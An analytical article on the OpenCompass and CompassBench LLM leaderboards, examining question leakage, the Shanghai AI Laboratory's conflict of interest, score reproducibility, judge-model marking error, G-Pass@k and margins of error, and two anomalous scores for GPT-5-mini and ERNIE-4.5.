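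A developer would still have to recognise the questions and work out the answers, since the team doesn't send the answer key. For open models, the team can avoid the developer's servers by running the model itself or using another host, such as SiliconFlow, from which it already buys some of its access. Adding new questions also limits how long a leaked one remains useful, but the January announcement doesn't give the share of old questions the team replaced.

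LLMEval, another evaluation project, limits how many of its questions developers see by giving each model a random 1,000 from a bank of 220,000. One test reveals less than half a percent of the bank. However, the smaller sample makes the scores less precise, with a margin of error of up to about three points if each answer is marked right or wrong. The OpenCompass team has more than 100,000 questions of its own and could do something similar.

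### A laboratory that ranks its rivals

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's own InternLM and Intern-S1 models compete with many of the models it ranks. 闻 overlooks these models when presenting the laboratory as relatively neutral, on the grounds that companies have an obvious conflict of interest when they test their own models and universities often lack the money to maintain a large platform.

Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, argue that the organisations that train models should be separate from those that evaluate them. Their main concern is companies such as Scale AI, which sells to model developers and also ranks their models. To show that bias can arise without cheating, they simulated two such companies, with GPT-4o as the staff of one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the staff of the other. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of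 a Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two copies' replies to 805 prompts.

Claude preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers 60.9% of the time and GPT-4o preferred it 49.3% of the time, so the choice of judge changed the result by more than 11 percentage points. Bansal and Maini calculate a separate "self-bias" for each judge, but both figures come from the same difference of 93 votes. Without a neutral standard, the experiment can't show which judge was biased, or whether both were.

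The same thing could happen on CompassBench's open-ended tasks, where a judge model compares the replies. According to 闻, Zhai's team has trained a judge to match human preferences and also wants to use it to guide model training. A model trained to satisfy that judge would have an unfair advantage in any ranking that used it. There is no evidence that the laboratory's models have benefited in this way.

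The laboratory's models are also absent from some of its recent rankings. The 2026 CompassAcademic table contains no InternLM or Intern-S1 model, and none of the 16 models the team added to CompassBench in January came from the laboratory. The reason is probably not technical, since OpenCompass's Chinese manual explains how to test Intern-S1. Leaving these models out avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but the laboratory still chooses the questions and weights that determine how its competitors rank.

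Some readers may also suspect a Chinese laboratory of favouring Chinese models. The January 2024 results count against crude favouritism, since GPT-4 Turbo came first and the laboratory's Chen Kai warned against treating the small gap behind it as parity. Lin Dahua, another scientist there, told Liu that many Chinese chatbots were good only for customer service and chatting, and could not be used in serious business. Two years later an American model, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, was first on both CompassBench and CompassAcademic.

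The weights used in the total score could also favor Chinese models, and this subtler bias is harder to rule out. Tool use counts for twice as much as language or reasoning, and in January 2026 司南 reported that GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Max had beaten GPT-5.2 on several measures of it. The extra weight makes sense now that people use models as agents, and nothing suggests that the team chose it to help Chinese developers. The team also publishes a separate ranking for each of the six abilities, so readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

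## Whether the scores can be reproduced

Outsiders can't rerun CompassBench because its questions are private, so reproducibility is mainly an issue for CompassAcademic. In the narrowest sense, a score is reproducible if the same settings give the same result. A tester who chooses different but equally sensible settings, such as a longer limit on replies, may get a different score even if neither tester made a mistake. Two testers can also get different scores for every model but still rank the models in the same order, which is what most readers of a ranking care about.

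### A configuration that keeps changing

In OpenCompass's reproduction guide, the user adds a model to the live configuration file, connects the judge model and starts the run with one command. The guide suggests a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, so the model chooses only among the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. The judge, CompassVerifier-32B, runs at a temperature of 0.001, so its verdicts should hardly vary.

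The guide doesn't list which models the team tested with the 32,000-token limit on replies and which with the 64,000-token limit. A model that needs 40,000 tokens to solve a hard AIME problem would fail under the lower limit but might succeed under the higher one.

A live file also makes old scores hard to trace. When the team changes the configuration, it updates existing scores to match, and it removes older models. Only five of the 58 models in OpenCompass's earlier table clearly reappear in the 2026 table, so an article that cites one of the other 53 has a score with no current counterpart. GitHub keeps old versions of files, so a reader who knows the date of a score can usually recover the configuration from that time, but this is hard to do without the date.

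Even the five models that stayed have different scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark that appears in both tables:

| Model | Earlier table | 2026 table | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 54.04 | 64.02 | +9.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 65.15 | 67.05 | +1.90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.68 | 69.07 | +1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.19 | 68.06 | −1.13 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.01 | 46.34 | −4.67 |

The earlier scores are consistent with one pass through the 198 questions and the newer ones with four, so some difference was to be expected. But if nothing else had changed, chance would rarely shift a score by more than about eight points, so QwQ-32B's ten-point rise probably also reflects a changed setting. On IFEval, all five models have exactly the same scores in both tables. New runs would be unlikely to match to two decimal places, so the team presumably reused the earlier scores.

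### When outsiders get different numbers

Early on, users had trouble reproducing OpenCompass's results. One found that many scores didn't match those on the website and asked on GitHub how to tell which version of each configuration file the team had used. The user was told that hovering over a score in the OpenCompass 1.0 ranking shows its configuration, but not why the scores differed.

Another user, running version 0.2.3 of the software with the official configuration, reproduced most scores but was up to 31 points off on some long-text tests. On two of these, the user's results were close to those published by the benchmark's creators. The user asked which of the two rankings to rely on.

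In a later case, *Ifeval score 55 on inst-level loose-accuracy*, Jamesunnc used OpenCompass to test the reasoning model QwQ-32B on IFEval and got about 55, while Alibaba reported 83.9 and OpenCompass's own table lists 81.52. The same script gave Llama 3.1 70B a score of 90. One possible explanation is that QwQ prints its reasoning before its answer and Llama doesn't. IFEval checks instructions such as word limits, which long reasoning would break. The reproduction guide includes a step that removes the reasoning, but users have to add it to the model's configuration.

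Testers also report very different scores on LiveCodeBench. In *Some errors were found in the model evaluation【Important】*, a discussion on Hugging Face, the developers of the Ring models report 82.71 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 88.22 for Gemini-3-Pro on version 6, while OpenCompass reports 75.43 and 82.86. Both testers rank Gemini higher, but mixing their scores could produce a misleading ranking. If the Ring developers' figure replaced OpenCompass's, DeepSeek-V3.2's average would rise by 1.2 points and overtake Kimi-K2-Thinking's, although the same change might have raised Kimi's average just as much.

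Testers sometimes use the same name for different sets of questions. OpenCompass's scores for LiveCodeBench version 6 are consistent with a set of 175 problems, the number that LiveCodeBench added in that version. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* applies the version 6 label to all problems from August 2024 to May 2025.

Matching the questions and settings doesn't always reproduce a score. In *Test GPT-OSS-120B on livecodebench*, a user of OpenAI's forum describes trying to match the results of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, for the open model gpt-oss-120b. The company's score was 87.8 at high reasoning effort. The user copied the prompt and settings, ran 315 problems three times each, and got 61. Medium effort gave 69, so more reasoning apparently made the model worse, which suggests a fault in the user's installation. OpenCompass's score for the model, on version 6 of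 LiveCodeBench, is 78.38.

Other leaderboards have the same problems. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports that the early LLaMA models got significantly different MMLU scores from two programs that ran the same benchmark. A user of that leaderboard also found that processing eight questions at a time instead of two lowered a reading-comprehension score from 20.6 to 14.6.

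### How the marking moves the score

The marking method is also part of the configuration. When the software combines a rule with a judge, in either the parallel or the cascaded mode, it accepts any wrong answer that either one accepts. If the rule accepts 1% of wrong answers and the judge 3%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the combination accepts 1 − 0.99 × 0.97, or just under 4%.

False acceptances, or wrong answers marked as correct, raise a model's score more when it gets more answers wrong. A model that fails 62% of HLE would gain about 2.5 points, while one that fails 7% of AIME would gain less than 0.3. False acceptances therefore make the gaps between weak and strong models look smaller.

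The judge's error rate is partly known. For *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1.3 million replies from over 50 models and removed those on which simpler judges agreed. People labelled the replies still in dispute, and most of the valuable cases went into a test set. CompassVerifier-32B judged 90.8% of the test cases correctly on average, against 81.1% for GPT-4.1. It did best on knowledge questions (95.1%) and worst on maths (84.1%). On the hard part of another group's test, it scored 89.7% with its own prompt and 86.8% with that group's prompt.

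These figures overstate the judge's error rate in ordinary use because the test leaves out easy cases. If one reply in ten were as hard as those in the test and the judge made no mistakes on the rest, its overall error rate would be about 0.9%. But the real share of hard replies isn't known and probably varies between benchmarks. Replacing CompassVerifier with GPT-4.1 would also produce somewhat different scores from the same replies.

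The judge can't correct a bad answer key. In an example configuration from OpenCompass, the prompt instructs the judge to treat the standard answer as definitely correct and not to solve the question itself. This stops the judge from replacing a correct key with its own wrong answer, but a mistake in the key then counts against every model that answers correctly.

According to *OpenCompass*, the software reports three accuracies in both modes: one based on the rule, one on the judge and one on the two combined. If the team published all three beside each score, readers could see how much of a model's result depends on the judge.

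### Getting it right every time

An average score also doesn't show how reliably a model answers correctly. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024) proposes G-Pass@k to measure this. The tester collects n answers to each question, of which c are correct, and calculates the chance that k answers drawn from them at random are all correct. This is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The final score is the mean over all questions. A looser version requires only a certain share of the k answers to be correct.

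For example, if a model answers a question four times and is right three times, its accuracy on that question is 75%. Both answers are right in three of the six possible pairs, so the strict score is 50%. If only one answer in each pair has to be right, the score is 100%.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory team collected 48 answers per question on LiveMathBench and set k to 16. DeepSeek R1 scored 81.1 when it gave its single most likely answer, but 69.5 when all 16 had to be right. OpenAI's o1-mini fell from 74.1 (an average over 20 answers) to 48.3. DeepSeek Distill Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek R1's output, fell only from 67.7 to 54.5, so it was behind o1-mini on the ordinary measure but ahead on the strict one. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may be steadier, but the example shows that a ranking can change even when the questions and marking stay the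 same.

CompassAcademic's headline average doesn't include this measure. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview's AIME score of 93.44 could mean that it always solves 28 of the 30 problems and almost never the other two. It could also mean that it solves every problem about 93% of the time, in which case it would have only a 34% chance of solving a given problem 16 times in a row.

### The margin of error

A benchmark's questions are only a sample, so each score has a standard error, usually calculated as the square root of p(1−p)/n, where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. The table applies this formula to GLM-5, which ranked second. The number of passes is inferred from the published scores.

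| Benchmark | Questions | Passes | GLM-5's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 | 1 | 93.16 | 1.09 |
| HLE, text only | 2,154 | 1 | 28.13 | 0.97 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4 | 85.35 | 2.51 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 32 | 95.83 | 3.65 |
| MMLU-Pro | about 12,000 | unknown | 85.23 | 0.32 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 175 | 6 | 86.19 | 2.61 |

Squaring the six errors, adding them, taking the square root and dividing by six gives the standard error of the average, which is 0.89 for GLM-5 and 1.07 for fifth-placed Kimi-K2.5. The 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so GLM-5's average of 78.98 could plausibly have been between 77.2 and 80.7 with other questions of the same kind. The second- and fifth-placed models are only 0.76 points apart.

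The formula ignores the repeated passes, so it somewhat overstates the error. If GLM-5 failed the same AIME problems on every pass, the 31 extra passes would add no information and the error would stay at 3.65. If all the problems were equally hard for it, 32 passes would be as good as 960 separate problems and the error would drop to 0.65. Competition problems differ in difficulty, so the actual error is somewhere between the two. More passes can't remove the part of the error that comes from having only 30 problems.

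A rerun of the ranking uses the same questions, so chance differences in the scores come only from randomness in the replies. Given the numbers of passes above, and assuming a single pass on MMLU-Pro, this randomness gives GLM-5's average a standard error of at most 0.39 points. Two runs with identical settings should therefore rarely differ by more than 1.1 points. A bigger difference suggests that the set-up has changed.

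Comparisons between models are also more precise than the separate margins suggest, because the models answer the same questions. An unusually hard set lowers both scores, so it affects the difference less. If the errors in Gemini's and GLM-5's averages were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 1.33, and Gemini's lead of 2.34 would fall just short of the usual threshold of about two standard errors. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 0.94 and the lead would pass the threshold. But GLM-5's lead of 0.76 over Kimi-K2.5 would still be less than one standard error, so it makes sense to treat second to fifth place as a tie.

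Calculating the real correlation requires results for each question, which OpenCompass's published predictions could supply for any model they cover.

### Two odd entries

In the 2026 table, GPT-5-mini scores 70.24 on MMLU-Pro, while GPT-5-nano, a smaller and cheaper model, scores 75.02. Mini is ahead on the other five benchmarks, by almost 15 points on GPQA Diamond. The 4.78-point gap on MMLU-Pro is hard to explain by chance, because the benchmark has about 12,000 questions and the gap is about eight standard errors.

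Kimi-K2-Thinking, o3 and Mimo-V2-Flash do about as well as mini on GPQA Diamond, and all three score between 83 and 85 on MMLU-Pro. If mini scored 83 on MMLU-Pro, its average would rise by 2.1 points and it would move from 15th place to 10th.

The other entry is suspiciously high. Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-300B scores 82.95 on GPQA Diamond, just above o3, but only 32.60 on AIME and 3.81 on HLE. GPT-4.1 scores about the same on AIME and HLE (35.31 and 6.04) but only 68.06 on GPQA Diamond. Randomness in the replies could account for only two or three points of the 15-point gap on GPQA Diamond. If ERNIE had scored 67 there, it would drop two places, to just below GPT-4.1 and Hunyuan-A13B.

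Failed requests are one possible reason for mini's low score. In *About the OCRBench*, which discusses a test of reading text in images, the OpenCompass team reported that Qwen-VL-Max's score improved after the team reran failed requests. If mini's true score were 83, about 15% of its MMLU-Pro requests would have to fail for it to score 70.24.

Another possible explanation is that the software failed to extract some answers, which may have happened before. In the earlier table, Tencent's Hunyuan-Standard-256k scored 15.15 on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would give about 25. A model scores that far below chance when many of its replies contain no answer that the software can read, or when it systematically picks wrong options. A limit on reply length could have the same effect by cutting off replies before the answer.

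Contamination could explain ERNIE's high score, since GPQA's questions are public, though it can't explain mini's low one. A marking error or a wrong number in the table could also explain ERNIE's score. In June 2024, a user reported on OpenCompass's GitHub page that even empty or incorrect replies could receive unexpected scores. ERNIE may also be unusually good at graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

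Scores from other testers would be a useful check, but the LiveCodeBench cases show that a different score alone wouldn't settle who was right. The original replies from mini would be more informative. If many of them are empty or stop mid-sentence, the cause is failed requests or the length limit. If they contain the right letter but the software marked them wrong, the cause is extraction. A tool that OpenCompass added in May 2026 can also search existing results for replies that got stuck in a loop.

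Someone could check whether ERNIE's answers were marked correctly by looking at its replies and the separate accuracies of the rule and the judge. If the marking was sound, they could rerun the model on GPQA Diamond with the answer options in a different order. A large drop in its score would point to contamination.
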